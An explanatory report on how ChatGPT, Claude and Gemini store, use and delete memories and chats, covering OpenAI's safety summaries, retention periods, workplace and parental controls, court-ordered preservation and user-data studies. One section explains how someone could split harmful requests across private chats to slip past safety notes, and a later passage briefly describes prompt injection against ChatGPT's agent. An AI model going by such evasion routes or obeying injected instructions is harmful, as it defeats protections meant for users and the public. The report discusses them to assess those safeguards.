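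The notes exist because a dangerous request can look harmless by itself. Suppose a user writes on Monday that a former manager ruined their life and deserves to be hurt. On Thursday the user opens a new chat and asks when people usually leave a certain office building. Thursday's message alone looks like an ordinary question about working hours. With a note about Monday's message in the context window, the model can decline to help and try to calm the situation.

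A separate model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI says the notes are narrow in scope and that it keeps them only for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant, and how long the model should take it into account. For now the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

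A safety summary is a form of persistent memory meant to make ChatGPT more cautious, not more helpful in general. ChatGPT can use this context in a temporary chat. It is less clear whether a temporary chat can also produce a new summary. OpenAI promises that temporary chats create no memories, but that promise may not cover safety summaries, because the company treats safety context as separate from memory.

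### How well the summaries work

OpenAI tested its changes on conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. When all the signs appeared in one long conversation, they improved by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, so the summaries may not account for all of the gains across conversations.

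These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting points. If they are relative improvements, a 52% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 50% to 76%, or only from 20% to about 30%. These were also internal tests of deliberately difficult cases, so they are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT responds safely in everyday use. After these tests, OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to its GPT-6 models in October 2026, according to its release notes. The company had tested several models in May to check that the gains would last, but it published the results across conversations only for GPT-5.5 Instant.

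OpenAI also graded the safety summaries. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying because a relevant summary can still be wrong, for example if it records the plot of a user's crime novel as something the user intends to do. The average could reflect many small errors or a few serious ones like this. Users can correct an ordinary memory, but OpenAI's announcement describes no way to read or correct a safety summary.

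OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries in ordinary chats. This is good evidence that most people will not notice the summaries, but weak evidence about the few people whom a mistaken note marks as dangerous. OpenAI gives no figure for how often that happens.

### The privacy objection

A user who turns memory off and then opens an Unpersonalized chat has asked twice for ChatGPT not to use past conversations. Safety summaries override that request, using some of the most sensitive information a person can share. Exame cites a survey by the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br in which 54% of generative AI users said they talk to these systems about feelings and emotions, and 52% said they share health data. If people suspect that ChatGPT keeps a note on their worst moments, some of those who most need to talk may say less.

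OpenAI says the notes are narrow, temporary and used only when they bear on a serious safety concern. The relevance score of 4.93 gives some support to the claim that they are narrow, since it suggests that the notes stick to safety matters, but it doesn't show how many users have one. OpenAI doesn't specify how long it keeps the notes, and "a limited time" could mean a week or a year. There is a reason to withhold the exact period, since a person planning violence could wait for the note to expire. That reason doesn't apply to the share of accounts with a note or the rate of mistaken notes, and publishing those figures would make OpenAI's claims much easier to judge.

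### What a private chat can hide

Most people have good reasons to use a private mode, such as a shared computer, an embarrassing symptom or a partner who reads their history. But keeping chats separate can also help someone who wants to stop the assistant from connecting their requests. A person planning an attack could ask about each step in a new private chat. Each question might look like homework, and the model would never have all of them in its context window at once.

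The company can notice such a pattern more easily than the assistant can. A temporary chat stays linked to the user's ChatGPT account, as Exame points out, and Google likewise stores its copies with the account. In principle, an investigator could read all the copies in sequence. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may look at user content to investigate abuse, among other reasons, but it does not explain whether it routinely compares temporary chats.

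The retention window limits how far back such a comparison could go. If OpenAI keeps each copy for the full 30 days, five questions spaced evenly over two weeks would all still be stored at the end. With a 72-hour window, as in Gemini, each copy would normally expire before the next question arrived. A longer window would make slower patterns detectable, but it would also expose everyone else's private conversations to leaks and legal demands for longer.

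As a possible compromise, the company can keep short safety summaries of a few worrying conversations instead of a full copy of every conversation. But the system has to detect the danger when it writes the summary. With a full copy, an investigator can reread an innocent-looking question after a later one has made its purpose clear.

This weakness matters for biology and cyber safety, where OpenAI suggests it may explore similar methods. People in a crisis often express distress or anger, so a single conversation can contain enough to justify a note. But someone working towards a biological weapon or a break-in at a power company could stick to questions that students and professionals also ask, and no single chat might stand out. Writing a note each time would create records on many innocent biologists and security engineers, so the scope would no longer be narrow. Such a project could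 also take months, and the notes would have to last as long. Both of the limits that OpenAI offers in answer to the privacy objection would therefore be harder to keep.

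## What disappears when a user deletes a chat or a memory, and when?

Most chats with an assistant stay in the user's history and can be used to create memories. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from view immediately, but memories, files and emails containing the same information are separate copies that the user may also have to delete individually. Products differ in which of these copies they delete along with the chat, and this changed in Claude in 2026.

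### One fact in ChatGPT, five deletions

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in January that they have epilepsy, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory. In February they upload a letter from their neurologist and ask what it means. They have also connected their Gmail account, which contains reminders of hospital appointments. In June another doctor finds that the diagnosis was wrong, and the user wants ChatGPT to forget it.

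No single button does this. Following the advice on OpenAI's memory page, as of October 2026, takes this user at least five steps.

| Step | What stays if the user skips it |
|---|---|
| Delete the saved memory, or the line in the memory summary | ChatGPT can go on using the diagnosis in its answers |
| Delete the January chat | ChatGPT may draw on the chat and form a new memory from it |
| Delete the February chat about the letter | Whatever the chat quotes or explains from the letter |
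| Delete the letter from the file store, called Library or Space | The whole letter, ready for use in later chats |
| Disconnect Gmail, or delete the emails there | ChatGPT can still find the hospital appointments |

The letter is easy to miss because it may be in the Library even though the user never put it there. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, ChatGPT automatically saves eligible files that users upload or create in a chat. Deleting the letter from the Library also removes it from any project that uses it, but passages from it may remain in chats. If the letter is in Google Drive and the user only opened it through the Library, they have to delete it in Drive.

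Gmail data, by contrast, starts outside ChatGPT and can leave copies inside it. If ChatGPT looks up a hospital appointment in Gmail while helping to plan a trip, that information stays with the conversation until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting Gmail only stops future access. It does not remove saved files, the memory summary or saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Deleting all of those does not disconnect Gmail.

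The user may also have archived a chat and forgotten about it, or mentioned epilepsy in their custom instructions. Archiving a chat removes it from the main list but doesn't shorten the time OpenAI keeps it. The settings have a button that deletes all chats, including those in projects. It would delete the January, February and March conversations along with everything else in the history, but not the saved memory or the letter.

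The order of deletion probably matters too. ChatGPT can form a new memory from the January chat while that chat is still in the history, so it makes sense to delete the sources first and the memory last. Users can also ask ChatGPT in a chat to "forget that I have epilepsy", but this adds another mention of epilepsy to the history, which using the settings page avoids. OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to take effect but doesn't say how long, so if ChatGPT mentions epilepsy an hour later, that doesn't prove the user missed a copy.

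### Why hiding a memory or switching memory off is not deletion

Picking "Don't mention this again" in the memory summary does not delete the chat, the letter or the emails, and anyone who can open the account can still read them. ChatGPT presumably has to keep some record of the subject in order to avoid it.

The option suits information that is true but painful. Someone whose father has died may want to keep the chats about planning his funeral, but not have ChatGPT bring him up when they ask for weekend ideas. The option is a poor choice for a mistaken diagnosis, because the wrong information stays in the account and could still influence an answer.

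Information can also return after a user switches memory off. If they turn Memory off in June, keep the January chat that mentioned their epilepsy, and turn Memory on again in September, the assistant can recall the epilepsy even though they never mentioned it again.

This happens because a background process writes the synthesised memory from the user's chats. If the user deletes only the memory, the process can write it again from the same chats. The same applies to turning off "Reference chat history", which also leaves the chats in place.

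A stronger option in the memory summary, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information shown there and switches Memory off, but again does not delete past chats. It is unclear whether it also deletes remembered details that the summary doesn't show.

To prevent rebuilding, the user has to delete the chats that contain the information. A long conversation about epilepsy may also contain a travel plan or a letter to an employer that the user wants to keep. They can copy these into a document outside ChatGPT before deleting the chat.

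### How long OpenAI takes to delete

A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and the user cannot recover it, even through customer support. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, adds that the company schedules the chat for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account or has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons.

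Neither exception has a stated limit, so 30 days is the normal period, not a guaranteed maximum. The legal exception has had practical consequences. While OpenAI was under a court order to keep deleted chats, it put a notice on its page about deleting chats, warning that recent legal developments might affect retention.

OpenAI also keeps the logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A file in the Library stays until the user deletes it, however old the chat it came from. Where the Library has a Trash folder, the user can restore a deleted file for up to 30 days. OpenAI also schedules deleted files for permanent deletion within 30 days, with the same exceptions as for chats. It isn't clear whether this second period starts when the file enters the Trash or when it leaves. If it starts when the file leaves, the neurologist's letter could survive for almost two months. The user can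 skip the wait in the Trash by choosing "Delete forever" there.

If the user uploaded the letter as reference material for a custom GPT, it stays until they delete the GPT. A file in a project stays until they delete the file or the project.

On workplace accounts, the organisation sets the retention period. Using a file does not extend this period on Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, so a file can expire even if someone opens it every week. After the file is deleted, OpenAI may keep it in backups for up to 30 more days. Some files that were never added to the Library can expire after 48 hours.

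Users can also delete more than they intend. Resetting a forgotten PIN for a locked ChatGPT chat permanently deletes any of the chat's files that only that PIN protected, and OpenAI's support staff cannot recover them.

### Claude: deletion used to spread, and now it doesn't

In the older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes its contents from the summary. Anthropic says the summary updates within 24 hours when a user creates, changes or deletes a chat. If our user had mentioned the epilepsy in only one conversation and deleted that conversation on Monday morning, the diagnosis would have been gone from the summary by Tuesday morning. The summary also drops conversations that expire under an organisation's retention policy.

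The version that replaced it in 2026 does not have this link. When a conversation expires or the user deletes it, the memories Claude made from it remain until the user deletes them one by one. If the user had allowed Claude to save a topic about their health, that topic would remain after the chat it came from was gone.

Anthropic's help page is not entirely consistent about whether deleting a conversation removes the related memories. Anthropic states specifically, once for individual users and again for organisations, that it does not. But it also writes that memory follows the existing retention policies for chats and "reflects changes to your conversations as they happen". Read alone, these more general statements suggest that deleting a conversation still removes the related memories, but the specific statement is safer to rely on.

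There is a reasonable case for each design. The older one protected people who think of the chat as the thing to delete, as most people probably do. But deleting old chats could also erase information the user wanted Claude to keep. Now someone can delete a hundred old chats and Claude will still know how they like their reports written. The risk is that a user deletes an upsetting conversation, assumes the subject is gone, and then sees it come up again in a new chat. Anthropic reduces this risk by listing every topic in the settings, but users have to know to check the list.

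The change affects what Claude can do as well as what it remembers about a person. If a user and Claude work out a procedure and Claude saves it as a topic, deleting the conversation no longer removes the procedure.

Deleting only the topic isn't enough either if the user has chat search, because Claude can still find the original passage. Claude users therefore now have to delete both the chat and the memory, much as ChatGPT users do. When Claude refers to an old chat, it links to the chat and offers to delete it, which makes old chats a little easier to find.

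Pausing memory deletes nothing, and ending the pause turns the setting for sensitive topics back on along with everything else the pause turned off. Users who want to delete more than single topics therefore have to reset memory. A reset also deletes the memories in projects, and users cannot undo it.

Resetting Claude's memory should have a more lasting effect than switching ChatGPT's memory off and on, because the new Claude saves topics during conversations rather than summarising them afterwards. But Anthropic describes the reset as deleting memories, not chats, so chat search could presumably still find the conversation about epilepsy.

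Users can also turn off "Include sensitive topics in memory", which removes the sensitive items Claude has already saved and keeps the rest. Our user could remove the diagnosis this way and keep the memories about their work, but they would also lose every other sensitive item, such as a dietary restriction for religious reasons. A note that the user avoids night shifts might stay if Claude had not recognised it as sensitive.

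### Anthropic's periods for chats

Anthropic deletes a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after the user removes it from their history, according to *How long do you store my data?*, an undated page for personal accounts. The page sets no expiry date for ordinary chats that the user keeps.

If the user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep the data in its training systems for much longer, up to five years, in de-identified form. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced this period and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The longer period covers only chats that the user starts or resumes while training is allowed, so a two-year-old conversation falls under it if the user reopens it to ask one more question.

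If the user later deletes such a chat, Anthropic promises not to train future models on it, but does not make clear whether the de-identified copy also disappears within 30 days. To leave a deleted chat out of later training, the company must either remove it before de-identifying it or be able to tell which copy came from which chat. If it can match them, the copies would be less separate from the account than "de-identified" suggests.

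When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. Deleting the chat may therefore have no effect on either record. After two years, Anthropic could still have a score that marks a conversation as dangerous but no longer have the text needed to check it. A novelist flagged for asking about poison would then have a harder time showing that the score was wrong.

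Anthropic keeps feedback for five years, much longer than it keeps a deleted chat. This includes the data a user submits by pressing the thumbs-up button under an answer about epilepsy.

### Gemini: an expiry date, with exceptions

Of the three companies, only Google describes a default expiry period for ordinary chats on personal accounts. Gemini's saved activity normally disappears after 18 months. According to Google's privacy notice of October 2026, users can change this to 3 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. They can also delete single chats, a day's activity or everything at once.

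Google says it aims to remove deleted activity from view immediately and then begins to delete it from its storage systems, whether the deletion is manual or automatic.

Turning off "Keep activity" affects only future chats. Earlier chats stay unless the user instead picks "Turn off and delete activity" from the same menu.

Deleting a chat removes more in Gemini than in the new Claude. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it to personalise answers. Gemini's profile is therefore closer to Claude's older summary, although Google gives no equivalent of the 24-hour limit. Instructions are separate from chats, so if our user had asked Gemini to remember the epilepsy, that instruction would remain after the chat was deleted.

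Several other things survive when a user deletes a Gemini chat:

- A public link to the chat keeps working until the user deletes the link.
- The Gem used in the conversation remains.
- Code, files and login cookies from tasks stay on Google's remote computer and browser. The user can clear them in the task settings.
- Information that Gemini passed to another app remains in that app.

The task files matter most to the abilities Gemini builds up over time. A user might delete every chat, expecting Gemini to start from scratch, while it still has access to the scripts it wrote for earlier tasks.

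If a user deletes an email from Gmail or a photo from Google Photos, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

The largest exception is for chats that human reviewers read, which Google keeps for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. Google disconnects these chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting activity doesn't remove them. A user who sets automatic deletion to three months could therefore still have a reviewed chat stored for three years.

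Separating chats from accounts is meant to protect users, and it makes it harder for a reviewer to learn who wrote a message, but it also means users can no longer delete those chats. Users can avoid review for product improvement by turning off Keep activity or using a temporary chat, but they have to do so before they write.

### What deletion cannot reach

Training puts the clearest limit on deletion. Training a model on a conversation slightly adjusts a very large number of weights, each of which also reflects many other texts, so the model contains no separate record of the conversation to delete. Anthropic says that if a user deletes a chat or withdraws permission, the data remains part of models it has already trained and of training runs in progress.

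The date of the deletion therefore matters as much as its thoroughness, and users don't know when the next training run will start. Opting out early is safer than relying on a later deletion, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's settings work differently. Anthropic promises that after a user turns training off, it will not use their previous or new chats for future training. OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so a ChatGPT user who opts out in June can't assume that a conversation from January is covered. Deleting that conversation may help, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it.

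OpenAI does not train its general models directly on data from connected Google apps such as Gmail, but it may train on text that the user copies into a chat, data that appears in ChatGPT's answer, and conversations that the user submits as feedback. For example, if a user asks when their hospital appointment is and ChatGPT replies with the date and the name of the clinic, that reply may be eligible for training. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps app data out of training even when it appears in the conversation.

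Training on personal facts probably does little practical harm. One remark about epilepsy is a tiny part of the training data, and Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive details. The concern is greater for general knowledge, because the purpose of training is to improve the model. If a chemist explains an unpublished technique in a chat and deletes the chat a year later, any ability that a new model has gained from the explanation remains available to all its users.

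Users also cannot delete de-identified data. OpenAI exempts it from the 30-day period, Anthropic may keep it longer for research or statistics, and Google's settings do not control how the company turns chats into anonymised data. One practical reason is that a company that has really cut the link to an account cannot tell which records belong to the user. The protection this gives depends on the text. For example, a message from the only vet in a small town, describing a rare illness, may identify its writer without a name.

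Deleting a chat or memory does not delete information the assistant has already shared with other services. ChatGPT may share relevant parts of a conversation with a connected app and, if Memory is on, existing memories. If it tells a travel company that the user has epilepsy and needs help during a flight, the company handles that information under its own privacy policy, and the user has to ask the company separately to delete it. Google likewise warns that deleting Gemini activity does not delete what other apps have received. When someone uses a web app that another user built in Gemini's Canvas feature, only the app's creator can delete the data entered into it.

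The table brings together the main periods for personal accounts. The dates refer to the providers' help pages and privacy notices.

| Data | How long it stays | Date of the provider's page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: chat in the history or archive | Until the user deletes it | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT: deleted chat | Hidden at once; permanent deletion within 30 days, unless de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | November 2026 |
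| ChatGPT: deleted saved memory | In logs for up to 30 days | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT: memory from past chats, after "Reference chat history" goes off | Up to 30 days; the chats remain | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT: file in Library or Space | Until the user deletes it; then up to 30 days in Trash where available, with permanent deletion scheduled within 30 days and the same exceptions as for chats | November 2026 |
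| Claude: deleted chat | Hidden at once; up to 30 days in storage | Undated |
| Claude: memory topic | Until the user deletes it, even if the chat has gone | Undated, 2026 version |
| Claude: older memory summary (Enterprise only) | Drops a deleted chat within 24 hours | Undated, 2026 version |
| Claude: chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Undated |
| Claude: chat flagged for breaking the usage policy | Text up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Undated |
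| Claude: feedback | 5 years | Undated |
| Gemini: saved chat | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit if the user chooses | October 2026 |
| Gemini: chat with Keep activity off | 72 hours | October 2026 |
| Gemini: chat seen by human reviewers | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it | October 2026 |
| Gemini: instructions | Until the user deletes them | October 2026 |
| Gemini: record of how often someone uses it | Until the user deletes their Google Account | October 2026 |

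## Who besides the user can keep, erase or switch off memory?

On a work account, the employer decides whether the assistant has memory at all, and on a linked teen account, a parent can turn it off. The provider can withhold memory from certain customers. A court can require a provider to keep chats that users have deleted, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

### Employers

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners have one switch for memory and another for sensitive topics, according to Anthropic's undated help page. Both are off until an owner turns them on. Members then manage their own settings, and Claude saves nothing about their health, religion or similar subjects unless they opt in themselves.

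When an owner turns memory off for an organisation, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's memories. Pausing memory on one account keeps the stored topics, but the help page describes no pause for a whole organisation. If an owner at a firm of 200 people turned memory off for an afternoon while the legal department looked into it, all 200 would lose what Claude had saved about their clients and deadlines, and turning memory back on would not restore it.

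Owners cannot directly view or edit a member's individual memories, but an employer can read them in the organisation's data exports. The exports also include incognito chats. If an employee drafts a complaint about their manager in an incognito chat, an owner can find it in an export even though it doesn't appear in the employee's own history.

Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits a memory. If a wrong note about discounts leads Claude to draft incorrect price quotes for a month, and someone then corrects the note, the log won't show who changed it or the original wording. If an owner exported the memory before the correction, that export might show the original wording.

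ChatGPT Business gives workspace owners a similar control. If an owner turns Memory off, OpenAI deletes the members' saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. When a user turns saved memories off on a personal account, OpenAI keeps them and schedules for deletion only what ChatGPT remembered from past chats. The FAQ doesn't cover what happens to memory from past chats in a Business workspace.

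People who join a ChatGPT Business workspace can merge their personal account into it, which irreversibly moves all their conversations and memories to the workspace and deletes the personal one. They then depend on their employer to keep even personal memories, such as details about their family, because the workspace owner could delete them by turning Memory off or deleting the workspace. People can avoid this by declining the merge. If a missed payment deactivates the workspace, OpenAI keeps its memories, and members get them back if the owner reactivates it.

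### Customers who cannot have memory

Anthropic does not offer Claude's memory to organisations with public-sector agreements, custom data retention agreements, or agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and it does not explain why. One likely reason for excluding custom retention agreements is that Claude's memories now last longer than the chats they came from. A law firm that had negotiated a short retention period could find a client's details still in a memory topic after the chats were gone.

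OpenAI's rules for healthcare and regulated workspaces differ between versions of memory. In January 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) listed Memory among the features included in these workspaces. Administrators can make the improved memory that arrived in June available to particular roles, but OpenAI's contract for handling patient data does not cover it, and staff should not enter patient information when using it. According to OpenAI's memory page, as of October 2026, this applies even when memory is restricted to a single project. OpenAI asks administrators to tell the members concerned, so the rule depends largely on staff knowing and following it.

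OpenAI also left ChatGPT's agent out of the included features in January, although administrators could enable it for work that did not involve patient data. The agent can visit websites and act in accounts where the user is logged in. OpenAI warned that the agent could expose sensitive data and was open to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has put in a web page or email. OpenAI did not say whether an enabled agent could read memory, which would give a hijacked agent more private information to leak.

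A provider can also replace the memory system for everyone. When Anthropic moved Claude users to a memory system with separate topics in 2026, it said some might think Claude had forgotten something, and advised them to paste the missing part back in from an export of their old memory.

### Parents

Parents have less power over memory than employers do. As of November 2026, a parent who links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can turn off a setting called "Reference saved memories", according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The setting is on by default where available, though it may be off in some regions. The teenager can see it but cannot change it while the accounts are linked.

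When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said that turning memory off stops ChatGPT from saving or using memories, but did not mention deleting them. If teen accounts work like other personal accounts, existing memories stay, and ChatGPT can use them again if the parent turns memory back on. By contrast, when a parent turns off Health, a feature that connects ChatGPT to health data from other services, OpenAI deletes the synced data, although the teenager's existing chats remain.

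The parental settings do not let parents view or delete individual memories, and they have no switch for temporary chats. Parents also cannot read the teenager's conversations. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so a chat that began before the parent turned memory off may continue as before.

The teenager can end these controls by unlinking the accounts at any time. OpenAI notifies the parent, who can then no longer manage the settings. The memory switch is therefore weak against a teenager who objects to it, though a stricter link might push them to open another account. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. Other account settings do not change automatically, so memory that a parent had turned off presumably stays off until the user turns it on.

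Parents who worry about a permanent record may also want to check "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for teenagers with linked accounts. The setting lets OpenAI use the teenagers' conversations to improve its models, and deleting a chat later does not undo that use.

### The court order of May 2025

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train models, and other news organisations also sued. They wanted records of ChatGPT's conversations to find out how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was regularly deleting some of these records, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted.

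In January 2025, the news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI preserve the records. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a blanket duty, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had still not said whether it would set the data aside without an order, and the news organisations had submitted figures suggesting the deletions were substantial.

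Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, required OpenAI to preserve and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). If many people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall deleted the conversation afterwards, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

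The order did not name temporary chats, but it covered them because OpenAI would normally delete them within 30 days. Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, noted that it reached "even private chats". According to OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or developers with an agreement that OpenAI would not store their requests and answers.

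OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she refused within days. She thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, according to a law firm's summary of the case, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI also appealed to the district judge.

The two sides reached an agreement, which the court approved on 9 October 2025. It ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September, so OpenAI could resume deleting new data on its normal schedule. But OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts chosen in the agreement.

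On 22 October 2025, OpenAI described the remaining data as a limited set from April to September that year. The order came in May, but chats that users had deleted in late April were probably still awaiting permanent deletion then. Someone outside the excluded regions who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore cannot assume that OpenAI has erased it.

Even if OpenAI still has a deleted chat because of the court's preservation order, ChatGPT should not be able to remember it. OpenAI stores the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can access, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI said the order did not change users' training settings. The order applied to output logs and did not mention saved memories. The order shows that a court can override a promised retention period, but it does not show that deleted information returns to the assistant's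 memory.

Maatman and colleagues expect similar orders in future cases and advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. Such systems could also protect users, because a court could then preserve the records it needs without stopping deletion for almost everyone.

### The dispute over the logs since 2025

The news organisations have also obtained a separate sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. They first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations' works, according to Andrew R. Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*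 (2026) reported.

Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, according to Lee. But he found that the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the material protected that interest enough. He also noted that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI.

The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Deleting a chat therefore kept it out of the sample that went to the plaintiffs' lawyers. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

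The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the May 2025 order. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), including The New York Times, asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly continuing to delete logs. They wrote that these deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million. Wang had already raised the question of "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with" at a hearing in February. OpenAI denies violating the order and opposed the request on 14 August, as Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

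If the news organisations are right, OpenAI deleted some people's chats, as it had promised them it would, even though the court had forbidden it. OpenAI's position is that it kept what the order required. Someone who deleted a chat that summer has no practical way to check whether OpenAI kept it.

The motion also describes copies that OpenAI had made for other reasons, including a set of 78 million de-identified conversations. Such copies can fall outside OpenAI's 30-day deletion period. OpenAI told the court that these copies came from the same pool of conversations as the sample of 20 million.

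The case continues, and The New York Times has asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, according to the September 2026 Tom's Hardware report *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*.

### The right to erasure in Europe

According to Maatman and colleagues, the agreement excluded European conversations for privacy compliance. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can require a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. They can also do so when they withdraw the consent the company relied on and it has no other legal ground for keeping the data.

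This right can cover an assistant's memory as well as the original chat. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a stored note about a user's epilepsy qualifies, as does the original message. Since Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory in the European Union and the United Kingdom, a user there who withdraws consent has a good argument that Google should erase the profile, not just stop using it. The regulation does not apply to anonymous data, but removing a name may not be enough to make data anonymous.

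A company can refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims or to comply with an obligation under European or national law. An order from a New York court does not automatically create such an obligation. The exception for legal claims might justify keeping some chats as evidence, but it seems less likely to justify keeping every deleted chat from every European user.

In 2025, OpenAI faced this conflict between an order to keep deleted chats and European privacy law. On its own page about whether the order violated that law, the company said it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that it was challenging the demand. Its June list of exempt customers did not include Europe as a category. European users' deleted chats therefore probably stayed on OpenAI's systems for months, until the agreement released the company from keeping them.

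## Do the controls work as described?

Researchers outside the companies have checked memory in two main ways. Some asked ChatGPT users to donate copies of their data and looked at what the assistant had saved. Others opened accounts for invented people, told the assistants about these people's lives, then deleted everything and asked about them again. Laboratory studies of experimental systems help explain why a deleted fact can come back.

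### Who decides what ChatGPT saves

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States. The users had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it for research. The files record each time ChatGPT wrote a saved memory and the user message just before it. The researchers found 2,050 such entries from 65 users and searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save", "store" and "note that". Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with such a command.

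A larger study found almost the same share in other countries. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed 95.36% of them as automatic. The data were collected in February 2026. They searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for typing errors by accepting words at least 80% similar to a command.

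Searching for words is a rough way to find commands. A user who writes "keep in mind that I'm vegan" gives a command but uses none of the trigger words that Dash and colleagues list. Those words are all English, while 60% of their participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search can also count messages that aren't commands, such as "how can I save money?", which contains a trigger word. Zaman and Hoque settled on 80% because looser matching picked up questions such as "do you remember the news?" These errors make the exact shares uncertain but are unlikely to change the result. Commands would make up half of the entries in the first study only if the search had missed about eleven for every one it found.

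OpenAI designed ChatGPT to save useful details without a request, so a high share of automatic entries doesn't mean that it malfunctioned. The evidence is less favourable on sensitive details such as health, which OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to leave out unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries and found that 7%, or about 140, contained data in the specially protected categories of European law, most often health. Even if all 84 detected commands had concerned such data, around 60 sensitive entries would have been saved without a command. The count is approximate because human annotators agreed with the model's labels on personal data only 74% of the time on average.

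Most entries were at least accurate. A model that compared them with the users' messages classified 77% as direct statements or paraphrases and 14% as logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak or no support, partly because the model had no access to files that users had uploaded. In some of the weaker entries, ChatGPT recorded a passing request as a trait of the user. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

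Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory concentrates health risks, but their figures give this little support. Their classifier put 41% of memory entries in a health category, compared with 21% of conversations. But most of those entries were in a category for details such as age, gender or occupation, and the classifier rated 82% of all entries as posing no health privacy risk. The share rated as high or extreme risk was 3.6% in both memory and conversations. The study is stronger evidence that ChatGPT saved some health information without being asked than that it saved such information disproportionately.

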